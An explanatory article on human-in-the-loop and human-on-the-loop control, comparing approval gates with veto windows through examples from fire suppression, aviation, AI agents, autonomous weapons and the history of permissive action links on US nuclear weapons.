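# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control: requiring a person to unlock a system, or letting it act unless a person overrides

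## What "in the loop" and "on the loop" mean

Many automatic machines leave part of the decision to act with a person. Designers can build such a machine so that it cannot act until a person authorises it, or let it act by itself and give a person the means to stop it. Both arrangements appear in weapons, industrial plant, aircraft and artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The choice between them matters most when the person is absent, slow or mistaken.

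A system that puts out fires in a computer room by flooding it with carbon dioxide can also suffocate anyone still inside. A smoke detector signals a control panel, which controls the gas valve, and a guard sits at a desk outside. An engineer could wire the panel so that smoke lights a lamp on the desk and the valve opens only if the guard turns a key. The engineer could also wire it so that smoke lights the lamp and starts a sixty-second timer, and the valve opens when the timer runs out unless the guard has pressed a cancel button. If the guard has fallen asleep, the version with the key leaves the valve shut, and the room may burn. The version with the timer releases the gas, even if the smoke came from a technician's soldering iron rather than a fire.

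The guard with the key is *in the loop*, meaning that the system cannot act without that person's contribution. The guard with the cancel button is *on the loop*, meaning that the system acts by itself while a person supervises it and can stop or change the action. The key is a *gate*, a point that the process cannot pass without a person's approval. The sixty seconds are a *veto window*, the time in which a person can still stop an automatic action. A system's *default* is what it does if the person does nothing. Either version can release gas when there is no fire, which is a *false activation*, or fail to release it when there is one, which is a *missed activation*.

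### From control loops to the weapons debate

The loop was originally a feedback circuit, in which a sensor takes a measurement, a controller compares it with a target, and an actuator changes what the sensor measures next. A thermostat and a boiler form such a loop. In the 1970s, engineers working on remotely operated underwater vehicles added a computer to the circuit, so that the vehicle could run under its own program for short periods while a person at a distance monitored it, reprogrammed it or took over from time to time. They called this *supervisory control*. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate such vehicles at different degrees of automation, and their work led to a ten-level scale that engineers still cite. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, reproduces the simplified version that Sheridan published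 in 1992, which is paraphrased below.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person does everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
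| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Chooses and acts with no human part at all |

The guard's key belongs at level 5 and the timer at level 6, which are adjacent on a scale of steadily rising machine authority. Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that this step differs in kind from the others, because approval becomes a time-limited veto and the person's silence now permits the action instead of preventing it. There is another boundary at level 7. From there upwards, the person learns of the action only afterwards, if at all, and can correct only what comes next.

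Aviation specialists of the early 1990s made much the same distinction between *management by consent* and *management by exception*. Under management by consent, pilots give the automation its goals and it flies by itself, but it needs their consent before each new phase of flight or certain critical procedures. The Airbus A320, for example, would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until a pilot took an enabling action. Under management by exception, the automation does everything the flight requires unless a pilot objects. Requiring consent keeps pilots aware of what the aircraft is about to do, though even supporters of this approach worried that pilots would come to give consent without much thought. Management by exception reduces the workload but can leave pilots with very little to do for hours.

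An override can also be awkward to use. Piper fitted its Arrow light aircraft with a device that automatically lowered the landing gear when it sensed low power and low airspeed, to prevent wheels-up landings. A pilot who wanted to fly slowly at altitude with the wheels retracted had to keep pressure on a bypass switch while needing both hands for the aircraft and engine controls.

Giving a whole machine a single level of automation hides differences between its functions. Inagaki describes how Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens in 2000 divided the work into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action, each of which designers can automate to a different level. An airliner's collision-avoidance system detects the other aircraft, predicts the conflict and selects a manoeuvre without human help. It then calls out "climb", and the pilots are supposed to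 start the manoeuvre within five seconds. Inagaki puts the system at level 4 because it cannot move the controls. The pattern is reversed when an engine catches fire during take-off. The pilots decide how to respond, but the aircraft's software controls when they are alerted and may delay the fire bell until the aircraft has reached, say, 400 feet.

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to using a single scale because it implies that more automation always means less human control. Shneiderman prefers separate axes for automation and human control, since a surgical robot can score high on both, and notes that Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. In some of Shneiderman's examples, the machine blocks the person's action until a condition is met. Reverse thrust on a jet engine engages only once a gauge in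 the landing gear registers that the aircraft is on the ground, and a car with a breath-test lock will not start for a drunk driver. The criticism counts against treating the scale as a series of steps that designers should climb. It is less of a problem for the distinction between levels 5 and 6, because a highly automated system can fall on either side of it.

The terms reached diplomats and campaigners through the debate over autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, adopted them in 2012, the same year the US Defense Department issued a directive on autonomy in weapons. By May 2014, when governments first discussed such weapons under a United Nations convention, attention had moved to the phrase "meaningful human control". In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) use a simple case to show why having a person in the loop did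 not satisfy the campaigners. A person sits in a room and presses a button every time a light bulb goes on, and each press fires a weapon. The weapon never fires without the person, who knows nothing about the target or the consequences. Horowitz and Scharre conclude that control also requires an informed and conscious decision, enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful, a tested weapon and a trained operator.

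### Necessary and corrective contributions

Baum and Laux want to replace the spatial picture of "in" and "on" with a causal one. They start from the confusion in current usage. Computer scientists apply "human in the loop" both to an annotator who labels the examples a learning system is least certain about and to a manager who could in theory override a hiring algorithm. The system can proceed without the manager but not without the annotator's labels.

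They define a person as in the loop of a decision process if and only if no run of that process can produce an effective output without the person's contribution. They call this role *constitutive*. They define a person as on the loop if and only if two conditions hold. First, every default run, in which nobody outside the process intervenes, produces an output. Second, there is at least one possible run in which the person steps in and prevents, modifies or overrides that output or the process itself. They call this role *corrective* and compare the person to a switch that can redirect the process but isn't needed for it to run.

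If a computer's result is not effective until someone signs it, the signatory is in the loop, however routine the signing has become. Someone who checks each output of a system that needs no signature, and who can intervene, is on the loop. When this person finds nothing wrong and leaves an output alone, they make no causal difference to it. Baum and Laux still see a purpose in the checking, because the person would have intervened if the output were faulty, so their silence certifies the outputs that pass. The terms describe a person's position rather than their diligence, so someone who clicks "approve" all day without reading is still in the loop.

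A person in the loop is necessary for every outcome, while a person on the loop is necessary only for the outcomes they change by intervening. The two roles can therefore look alike in a control room when problems force the person on the loop to intervene.

Some systems fit neither definition as a whole. A system that acts by itself in easy cases and waits for approval in doubtful ones doesn't need a person for every output, but it also doesn't produce an output on every default run. The solution is to classify the easy and doubtful cases as separate processes.

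Corrections also differ in their timing, and Baum and Laux distinguish three modes:

- *Synchronous* correction takes place before the individual output takes effect. The guard's cancel button is of this kind.
- *Asynchronous* correction follows a later review, such as a daily log or a weekly audit, and changes how the system will behave in future. The guard's employer might read the discharge records each month and replace a faulty detector.
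- *Anticipatory* correction sets limits before the system operates, as when the employer chooses how much smoke should start the timer. It differs from ordinary design because the same people can inspect the results and revise the limits during the system's working life.

Only synchronous correction can fix the decision under review. Correction can be synchronous even after a delay. Baum and Laux include periodic review of a batch of decisions, provided the batch goes out only after the review. But this example fits poorly with their treatment of sign-offs. If the batch cannot go out until a reviewer releases it, the reviewer is a gate. The example is clearly correction only if the batch goes out automatically when the review period ends.

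A person's causal position does not determine whether their judgment is independent of the machine's. Baum and Laux compare a judge, who weighs a computer's risk score against separate legal reasoning, with an intensive-care clinician who has worked with an early-warning system for years. The clinician can override the system, but using it for so long has shaped their own sense of which patients are in danger. Baum and Laux propose asking whether the person could in principle have formed the same judgment by other means. If not, the person can still override the system, but the override is less valuable as a separate check.

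### Enabling, ordering and executing

In ordinary speech, words such as "activate" and "authorise" do not distinguish between three acts. *Enabling* a system puts it in a state where it can act. *Ordering* it to act means deciding that it should act on this occasion. *Executing* the order means physically carrying it out.

Enabling, ordering and executing can be separate steps in the fire system. Each evening the guard checks that the computer room is empty and enables the system by turning a key that arms the panel. If smoke appears during the night, the panel orders a discharge after sixty seconds unless the guard cancels. The valve executes the order. The guard is in the loop for enabling, on the loop for ordering and has no part in executing, so whether the system has a human in the loop depends on which step is meant.

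Two further terms describe only how a system is enabled. With *human unlocking*, the system cannot act until a person authorises it. With *automatic unlocking with override*, the system enables itself when set conditions arise, but a person can cancel the unlocking. An unlocked system may still need an order before it acts.

Armed forces divide these acts among many people. According to Horowitz and Scharre, at least 30 countries have defensive systems that can engage incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft under human supervision. People set the rules of engagement, decide when to activate the system and can turn it off, but they don't approve each shot. The crew is therefore in the loop for activating the system and on the loop for each shot. In a planned air strike against a fixed target, lawyers, staff officers and commanders may select and authorise the target. A pilot, who may have had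 no say in that choice, releases the weapon, and a computer guides it. Horowitz and Scharre hold each person responsible for the act they perform, which works only if everyone knows which act each person performed.

A person can also hold several positions at once, so "in the loop" and "on the loop" are meaningful only when the loop is specified. Baum and Laux describe a driver in a partly autonomous car. The car changes lanes only when the driver confirms, so the driver is in the loop for lane changes. It reroutes around traffic by itself, but the driver can override the route, so the driver is on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, but a driver who can adjust its sensitivity beforehand has anticipatory control over it.

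A person who both operates and oversees a process may be too involved to judge it, because the process runs only if they keep acting. Baum and Laux suggest a separate overseer at a higher level of the organisation or, where that is not feasible, a display that shows operators when their judgment differs from an independent benchmark.

### Objections to the metaphor

Several writers would rather stop using the loop terms altogether. In the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021), Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen complain that policymakers adopted "on the loop" to move people further away from the systems they are supposed to control. They define the loop as the whole assembly of sensors, actuators, data and code, which they say no single person can understand and oversee. Writers also use the terms inconsistently. Leins and Kaspersen describe the person "in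 the loop" as someone who could halt the system, but under Baum and Laux's definitions a person with only that power is on the loop.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) traces the confusion over "in the loop" to two meanings of "loop". Keeping a colleague in the loop means passing on information, normally without expecting any action in return. In a control loop, instructions go back to the machinery that supplied the measurements. A remotely operated robot works this way. A system that scores credit applications does not, because its data come from many places and its decisions are not routinely sent back to them. The phrase can therefore suggest that a person has control when they only receive information. The paper uses "humanwashing", modelled on "greenwashing", for language that presents a system in the best light without disclosing what the human does. It accepts that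 a loop exists when people's feedback trains a learning system, but that loop was never meant to provide oversight.

Wilson and colleagues recommend replacing the slogan with questions about who is involved, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether the intervention has any effect. Their objection is persuasive as a complaint about language, but there is still a causal difference between a machine that acts unless someone halts it and one that waits for a positive instruction. Which of these a machine does is one of the design questions they want answered, although they regard it as one dimension of many.

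Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, offer a more exact measure of the human part. They borrow the *oracle machine* from the theory of computation, a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source and continue with the answer. The human is the source. If T is the program and *f* stands for the human's answers, the two together compute a result written T<sup>f</sup>. A question counts as a *real query* only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible outputs. The power to stop the machine with no output does not count. Three types of set-up follow:

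- In *trivial monitoring* there are no real queries. The program's result does not depend on the human, who can only let it finish or stop it.
- In *endpoint action* there is exactly one real query, at the end, and the answer is the output.
- In *involved interaction* there are several real queries, possibly without any limit fixed in advance.

A route planner, for example, can present one route for the driver to accept or reject, offer a list of routes to pick from, or consult the driver throughout about times, stops and types of road. Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction, because each real query reveals something about what the program is doing and breaks one large opaque process into smaller ones. However, this also mixes human and machine contributions, which makes it harder to establish which of them caused a failure. They also warn that formally equivalent interactions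 can differ in practice. Twenty yes-or-no questions are formally equivalent to a single choice from a list of 2<sup>20</sup> options, but nobody can choose from a list of more than a million.

The two classifications differ on a driver who must accept or reject a single route. Chiodo and colleagues call this trivial monitoring, because the driver cannot alter the route. For Baum and Laux, the driver is in the loop if the car cannot set off without acceptance. The first classification depends on how much a person can change, and the second on whether anything happens without that person. Both guards in the computer room can only permit or prevent the release of gas, so Chiodo and colleagues' formal scheme puts the key and the cancel button in the same class. It does not account for the fact that gas can be released while the guard is asleep if the system has a cancel button, but not if it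 needs the guard's key.

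## What happens when the human does nothing

The key and the cancel button in the computer room give different results only when the guard fails to respond. A guard who sees a fire turns the key or leaves the cancel button alone, and either system releases the gas. A guard who sees a soldering iron leaves the key alone or presses the button, and neither system releases it.

### Gates, vetoes and backups

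Engineers can write each arrangement as a logical rule. A gate follows "machine AND human", so it acts only when the machine signals and the person approves. A veto follows "machine AND NOT human stop", so it acts when the machine signals and nobody objects. A third arrangement, the *manual backup*, follows "machine OR human". In the computer room, this would be a handle by the door that releases the gas whether or not the detector has sensed smoke.

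| Situation | Gate | Veto | Manual backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine signals, person wants action | Acts | Acts | Acts |
| Machine signals, person objects | Does not act | Does not act | Acts |
| Machine signals, person does nothing | Does not act | Acts | Acts |
| Machine does not signal, person wants action | Does not act | Does not act | Acts |

The gate and the veto differ only in the third row. Only the backup protects against a detector that misses a fire, but it doesn't let the person prevent a false activation. Many systems therefore combine a backup with a gate or a veto.

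The two designs differ in whether the machine acts when it has signalled and nobody responds. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) describes a system for controlling AI agents inside companies. The system sends sensitive actions, such as permanently blocking a bank account, to a person for approval. If the request times out, the software terminates or holds it, depending on the company's settings. The account stays open in both cases, so the approval step is a gate. If the software were set to continue with the action after the timeout, the same approval screen would be a veto.

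When a system acts unless a person overrides it, a supervisor who has checked the signal and agrees with it sends the machine the same input as one who is asleep. A reader of the log therefore can't tell which uncancelled actions had the silent certification that Baum and Laux describe. When a person must unlock each action, there is at least evidence that somebody approved it.

### Two keys and voting

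A two-key system requires a second person to approve the action, so the rule becomes "machine AND first person AND second person". One person can no longer cause a false activation alone, but either person's absence now blocks the action. If each person independently responds in time on 90% of occasions, both respond on only 81%. In a system that acts if nobody cancels, giving a second person a cancel button makes it less likely that the action goes ahead unexamined. That happens only when both people fail to respond, which is 1% of the time at the same response rate, although either person can now cancel a warranted action by mistake.

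Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, studied the same trade-off among managers who accept or reject projects. If one manager accepts a certain kind of project with probability *q*, two managers who must both approve accept it with probability *q*². If either may accept it alone, the probability is *q*(2 − *q*). A committee of *n* people that needs at least *k* votes accepts it with probability

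Σ C(*n*, *j*) *q*<sup>j</sup> (1 − *q*)<sup>n−j</sup>, summed from *j* = *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* people from *n*. The figures below apply these formulas to an illustrative manager who accepts 90% of good projects and 10% of bad ones.

| Rule | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One manager | 90% | 10% |
| Both of two | 81% | 1% |
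| Either of two | 99% | 19% |
| Any two of three | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| Two pairs; both members of either pair | 96.4% | 2.0% |

Sah and Stiglitz show that whether to require approval from both reviewers or only one depends on the projects the reviewers disagree about. If those projects are worth accepting on average, one approval should be enough. If not, a second approval is worth requiring, and it is worth more when bad projects are common or expensive.

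Two of three does better than one manager on both kinds of error, as do the two pairs. Adding layers can bring the errors as close to zero as the designer likes, but Sah (1991) notes that complete reliability would take infinitely many components, at infinite cost. The calculation also assumes that reviewers' errors are independent, so two officers reading the same faulty screen provide much less protection than the table indicates. Extra reviewers also take time, which an emergency may not allow. Sah and Stiglitz leave this delay out of their basic model.

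### The cost of each default

A comparison of the gate and the veto needs four quantities:

- *p* is the probability that a signal is genuine, given that the machine has raised it.
- *r* is the probability that the person responds in time. A supervisor who examines the signal and decides to let the action proceed counts as having responded.
- *F* is the cost of a false activation.
- *M* is the cost of a missed activation.

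The value of *p* can be low even when the detector is good. Suppose a fire breaks out on one night in a thousand, and the detector catches 99% of fires but also goes off on 1% of nights without one. Only about 9% of its alarms are genuine, because nights without a fire are far more common.

Suppose also that people judge equally well under both designs. Whenever the person responds, the two designs then produce the same decisions and the same average loss, which can be called *J*. When the person doesn't respond, the gate stays shut. This is a mistake only if the signal was genuine, so the average loss is *pM*. The veto design acts, which is a mistake only if the signal was false, so the average loss is (1 − *p*)*F*. Weighting each case by how often it occurs gives:

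loss(gate) = *rJ* + (1 − *r*)*pM*

loss(veto) = *rJ* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*)*F*

The term *rJ* disappears when the first line is subtracted from the second:

loss(veto) − loss(gate) = (1 − *r*)[(1 − *p*)*F* − *pM*]

The gate is better when this difference is positive. Unless the person always responds, 1 − *r* is positive, so the sign depends on the bracket alone. The bracket is positive when (1 − *p*)*F* is greater than *pM*. Adding *pF* to both sides turns this into *F* > *p*(*F* + *M*), and so the gate is better exactly when

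*p* < *F*/(*F* + *M*).

A more reliable person makes the choice between the designs matter less, but doesn't change which one is better. If the person always responds (*r* = 1), the designs are equivalent. If the person never responds (*r* = 0), a system with a gate never acts, while a system with a veto acts on every signal.

Doctors have used the same threshold since the 1970s to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give it as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who does not. Replacing *B* with *M* and *H* with *F* gives *F*/(*F* + *M*). *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the rule to donated kidneys, which software can keep in the normal order of offers or route outside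 it. If wrongly keeping a kidney in the normal order does twice as much harm as wrongly routing it outside, the software should keep it there only when the probability that it belongs there is at least two-thirds.

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, use similar inputs to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. They compare their error rates, whereas the formula above keeps the same person and machine and changes only the default.

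In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) analyze a car whose driver has not reacted to sudden braking ahead. The computer can sound a warning, which does nothing unless the driver brakes, or it can brake by itself. Automatic braking prevents the accident if the computer correctly detects both the danger and the driver's inaction. A warning succeeds only if the driver also responds, so automatic braking prevents at least as many accidents. A false detection is equally likely in both cases but does more harm with automatic braking, because the car behind may run into the one that stops. Inagaki and Sheridan do not quantify these harms, so their model cannot be used to determine when the harm from false stops would outweigh the benefit of preventing accidents.

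Two examples show how far the threshold can move. The figures are illustrative, not estimates of the real costs.

A *reactor trip* is the rapid shutdown of a nuclear reactor's chain reaction. Suppose an unnecessary trip does 1 unit of harm and failing to trip when necessary does 10,000. The threshold is then 1/10,001, so the veto design is better unless fewer than about one signal in 10,000 is genuine. If one signal in 100 is genuine and the operator responds 90% of the time, the harm from silence averages 10 units per signal with a gate and about 0.1 with a veto. Raising the response rate to 99% reduces both figures to a tenth, and the veto is still better.

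Suppose a nuclear launch on a false warning does 100 units of harm and a failure to launch after a real attack does 1. Launching by default is then justified only if the warning is more than 100/101, or about 99%, likely to be genuine, so 95% is not enough. If half the warnings are genuine and the person responds 90% of the time, silence causes an average of 5 units of harm per warning with a veto, where the system launches unless stopped, and 0.05 with a gate, where it launches only if approved.

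For some signals, the best policy is to act every time. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) analyses a control-room operator who receives an alert that a milk container is empty and ready for cleaning. The alert is right with probability 0.99997. An unnecessary inspection costs 750 Israeli shekels, and cleaning a container that still holds milk costs 5,040. At these costs, cleaning is the better choice whenever the probability that the container is empty exceeds about 0.87, so the operator should start cleaning even when they suspect that the alert is false. The paper assigns the operator zero responsibility for the choice, because they only convert the alert into the prescribed action. Requiring the operator's approval here would only add the risk that nobody responds.

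A machine that estimates *p* separately for each signal can have different defaults for different signals. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) uses two cut-offs. The software accepts cases above the upper one, rejects cases below the lower one and sends the rest to a person, with a limit on how many that person must review. In the model, reviewers make no mistakes, which makes human review look better than it would be in practice.

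The loss formula leaves out the burden of asking for a person's attention. According to *Act or Escalate?* (2026), an AI system should pass a decision to a person when its probability of being right is below 1 − *c*/*w*, where *c* is the burden of asking and *w* is the harm from a wrong action. If asking counts as 1 and an error counts as 20, the system should ask whenever it is less than 95% likely to be right. A system that overestimates this probability by five percentage points will still act alone when it is only 90% likely to be right.

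### When a veto is real

A person can use a veto only if they have time to notice the signal, understand it, decide what to do and act, all within the veto window:

*t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) ≤ veto window

Suppose the guard takes 10 seconds to notice the lamp, 25 to check a camera, 10 to decide and 5 to reach the button. The total is 50 seconds, which fits within the 60-second timer. If the employer also requires a 20-second call to a supervisor, the total rises to 70 seconds and the gas is released before the guard can press the button. These times vary from night to night, so *r* is the probability that the total fits within the 60 seconds. Even if the total averages 50 seconds, it may exceed 60 on many nights.

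A gate also has a deadline, because the fire spreads while the guard is thinking. The formula uses the same *r* for both designs, which amounts to assuming that the two deadlines are equally demanding. Designers can lengthen a veto window by delaying the action, but then a real fire burns for longer even when the guard agrees with the machine. Waiting can also make the machine more accurate. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that a car's computer would raise fewer false alarms if it collected data until the last possible moment, but a driver who depended on its warning would then have less time to brake.

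In the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), the engineer John McDermid says that people need knowledge and skill as well as time to intervene, and that the knowledge should come from a source independent of the system. Skills fade when people seldom use them, as may happen to drivers of highly automated cars. Where people cannot intervene in time, McDermid says that human control lies in the earlier decision to let the system operate.

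Michael Santoro goes further in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy. He imagines soldiers who have a report linking an unspecified white van to a threat and then see a white van. Santoro argues that if contextual cues such as the van's movements are systematic enough to guide a soldier, a model can use them too, and that if the situation is too new for the model, a stressed soldier is unlikely to do better. He concludes that commanders and designers should decide in advance how to balance missed threats against harm to civilians, and that operators should watch for a system that is going wrong rather than second-guess individual decisions.

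This argument is weaker where operators have information that the system lacks, since Santoro assumes they don't. It also doesn't settle what the default should be. If human intervention is unreliable, *r* is low and more outcomes depend on the default. A white van is weak evidence of a threat, so *p* is low, and killing civilians makes *F* high. On those assumptions, Santoro's doubts about last-minute judgement support keeping the weapon inactive when nobody responds.

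### Where the simple comparison breaks down

The threshold holds only if people respond as often and judge as well under both designs. People may pay a different kind of attention when asked to approve than when left to object, and a small difference can reverse the result. If *F* = *M* = 1, *p* = 0.4 and *r* = 0.9, the gate is better by 0.02 units per signal. But if people who approve let through five percentage points more of the false signals than people who supervise, the gate's losses rise by 0.027 units per signal, and the veto becomes the better design.

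Silence may also be more common in real emergencies than in false alarms, because smoke can overcome a guard or a missile can destroy a command post. The threshold therefore applies to the probability that the signal is genuine *given that nobody has responded*. Suppose that half of all signals are genuine, and that the person fails to respond to 90% of the genuine ones but only 10% of the false ones. Then 90% of unanswered signals are genuine, so silence is evidence of an emergency and strengthens the case for acting by default.

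An enemy can exploit either default. They can block an action that needs approval by jamming the channel that carries the approval, or trigger one that proceeds unless vetoed by feeding the system a false signal and cutting the line to the cancel button. Once an enemy can choose when the system receives no response, the past frequency of silence is a poor guide to *r*, and designers have to ask which attack would do more harm.

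The formula treats a late response as no response, but people can still correct some mistakes late. A guard who wakes after five minutes can turn the key and save part of the equipment, but nobody can recover gas that has already been released. If a late approval typically avoids half the loss, the effective loss from a missed activation is *M*/2. With *F* equal to *M*, the threshold rises from one-half to two-thirds, which favours the gate. An action that people can quickly undo has a smaller *F*, which favours the veto.

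*F* and *M* may also fall on different people. The technician in the computer room would suffer from a false discharge, while the company would pay for burnt equipment. The threshold therefore depends on who sets the two values. Djulbegovic and colleagues include a patient's priorities by weighting the harms of treatment relative to the harms of the disease. In their version, doubling that weight doubles the probability of disease at which treatment becomes worthwhile.

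They also warn against counting the same risk twice. Some diseases are defined by the event that treatment is meant to prevent, such as a new blood clot, so the chance of a clot can enter both the probability and the loss. The same error is possible with a reactor. If *p* is the probability that the core will be damaged without a trip, *M* should be the full loss from that damage. Multiplying *M* again by the chance of damage would understate the loss from a missed trip.

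### Fail-safe states

Engineers often call a system with a good default *fail-safe*. Under the narrower definition in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)'s *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991), a component or system is fail-safe against a given failure if that failure leads directly to a safe condition, without relying on a second system to start up. The same equipment can be fail-safe against a power cut but unsafe when a valve sticks, so the IAEA considers the term meaningful only for a stated failure and situation.

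Anyone who calls a system "fail-safe" also has to say which condition is safe, and for whom or what. If the fire system loses power, a valve that springs shut protects a technician in the room, while one that springs open protects the computers. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines *fail safe* as a way of ending a system's functions that prevents damage to specified data, property or life, but notes that the failure may still compromise security. For example, a door that unlocks in a power cut lets people escape but also lets thieves in.

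Human silence can be treated as one of these failures. The IAEA uses *grace period* for the time during which a plant's safety function is assured without any action by its staff. Calculating it requires a list of accidents and a limit on the radiation released. A veto window differs from a grace period because the machine acts if no one overrides it before the window closes.

Switching off is not always safe either. McDermid's example of an automatic off switch is a stock exchange that suspends trading in a share when its price leaves a set range, but a self-driving car on a busy road has to keep working for perhaps tens of seconds until it can stop at the roadside, which McDermid calls its *minimum risk state*. A ship may need several days to reach port, or may be able to stay where it is and wait for a rescue crew. In such cases the default is a series of actions that the machine must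 carry out correctly, even though part of it may already have failed.

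## Nuclear weapons that a human must unlock

In the illustrative figures for nuclear launch above, acting on a false warning did a hundred times as much harm as failing to answer a real attack, and the gate was the better design. Nuclear-armed governments want to avoid both failures. They require a weapon that always works when a legitimate authority orders its use and never works otherwise, which the political scientist Peter Feaver called the *always/never dilemma*. *When the world's at stake*, published by War on the Rocks, explains that "never" keeps the weapons under political control, while "always" comes from the belief that deterrence depends on retaliation being certain, even after a surprise attack. In a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Scott Sagan wrote that US commands had been "asked to do the impossible". Political leaders wanted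 them to be able to destroy an enormous variety of Soviet targets at a moment's notice, on any day of the year.

A lock cannot meet both demands equally well, because it adds a condition to every launch, authorised or not. Suppose a weapon works 98% of the time when someone orders its use, and the unlocking code reaches the crew 95% of the time. Requiring the code reduces the chance of a successful launch to about 93%. Sending the code by a second, independent and equally reliable route raises the chance to almost 98%, but every extra route or code-holder is another way for the code to reach the wrong person.

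The US Air Force has its own names for the two demands. In *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article, Wiese describes *positive control* as the ability to launch when the president orders it, whatever the obstacles, and *nuclear surety* as the ability to prevent any launch the president has not ordered.

The U.S. Air Force's *Fletcher Committee Report* (1961) compared several ways of controlling Minuteman, an intercontinental missile the Air Force was then preparing to keep in underground silos. The committee preferred a design in which each missile stayed disabled until officers operated a separate enabling switch. It rated this design the safest against unwanted launches but only marginal for launching selected missiles after an attack, because each group of ten missiles could then be controlled only if its own launch centre survived.

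### Locks for the weapons in Europe

The United States first put coded locks on its nuclear weapons in Europe, many of which allied aircraft and missiles would have delivered. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, President John F. Kennedy wondered whether US control of these weapons complied with the law. Officials also feared that an ally might seize a weapon or a mentally ill person might try to fire one. Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for locks were under way.

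The plans appear in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), which contains Kennedy's decision and a memorandum from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. "Permissive link" was an early name for what became the *permissive action link* (PAL), a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from being armed without the right code. Wiesner listed four possible aims for such a device, each technically harder than the one before:

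1. Stop a psychotic individual from using a weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements of US control.
3. Prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces during high tension or combat.
4. Make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that had seized it.

Wiesner wrote that existing safeguards met the first aim in part, and that fully achieving the last would require a way to make a weapon destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. He expected the available equipment to give probably decisive protection against individuals and to deter unauthorised use by the forces holding the weapons.

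The equipment was simple. Aircraft bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that opened with a preset number. On bombs that could not easily take this lock, technicians would fit a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, which the bomb needed to work. Custodians would keep the arming plugs for these bombs, artillery shells and short-range missiles in safes that could destroy their contents. Wiesner had no equipment to propose for the Davy Crockett, a very small weapon that troops might carry close to the front.

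On 6 June 1962, in National Security Action Memorandum 160, Kennedy chose the widest of five options for the programme, covering American as well as allied forces under NATO. It would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964. He could have limited the programme to the missiles in Turkey and Italy and to allied aircraft on alert, at a cost of $2.9 million. In March 1963 the U.S. National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the work top priority.

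Wiesner also asked for an electronic lock inside every future weapon and for research into self-destruction. Public histories describe later generations of PAL that partly met these requests. These PALs used longer codes and refused further entries after a limited number of wrong ones, and some weapons gained a way for their custodians to disable them. A limit on tries protects against guessing, but a crew with the right code can lock itself out by mistyping under pressure.

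How much a PAL changes depends on who has the number that unlocks it. Wiesner noted that any level of command could hold it, including the American officer guarding the weapon. That officer would then control the unlocking, and the weapon would be as ready for use as it had been without a lock. If a distant headquarters kept the number, the weapon would be useless until headquarters sent a message to unlock it. Wiesner called this a problem of communication and management that could be very simple or very complex, and pointed out that any controlled force already needed a way to transmit the order to fire.

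### From the order to the missile

The United States keeps about 400 Minuteman III missiles ready to launch. Two officers are always on duty in each of the underground launch centres that control them. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer and later critic of US launch procedures, lists the crew's tasks (Blair 2007). The officers take launch keys and codes from their safes and compare the codes with those in the launch order. They then insert the keys, enter the number of the chosen war plan and the enabling code that came with the order, and turn the keys. Blair says the whole procedure takes one to two minutes.

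The crew authenticates the order, unlocks the missiles and executes the launch in separate steps. An Air Force officer quoted by Wiese compares enabling a missile to cocking a single-action pistol, which still needs someone to pull the trigger. Turning the keys sends a *launch vote* to the missiles, and a launch requires votes from two crews.

| Step | Who performs it | Gate, or able only to object? |
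|---|---|---|
| Decide to launch | President | Gate |
| Send the order and enabling code | Command-post staff | Gate as a group, since the order can travel by several routes |
| Authenticate the order | Launch crew | Gate for that crew's vote, but not for the launch |
| Unlock the missiles | Launch crew | Gate as a group, since other crews can also enable them |
| Turn the keys | Both officers in a crew | Each is a gate for their crew's vote |
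| Cast a second vote | Another crew or an airborne command post | Gate as a group |
| Inhibit the launch | Any other crew | Can only object, and other crews can override the objection |
| Recall a missile in flight | Nobody | Neither |

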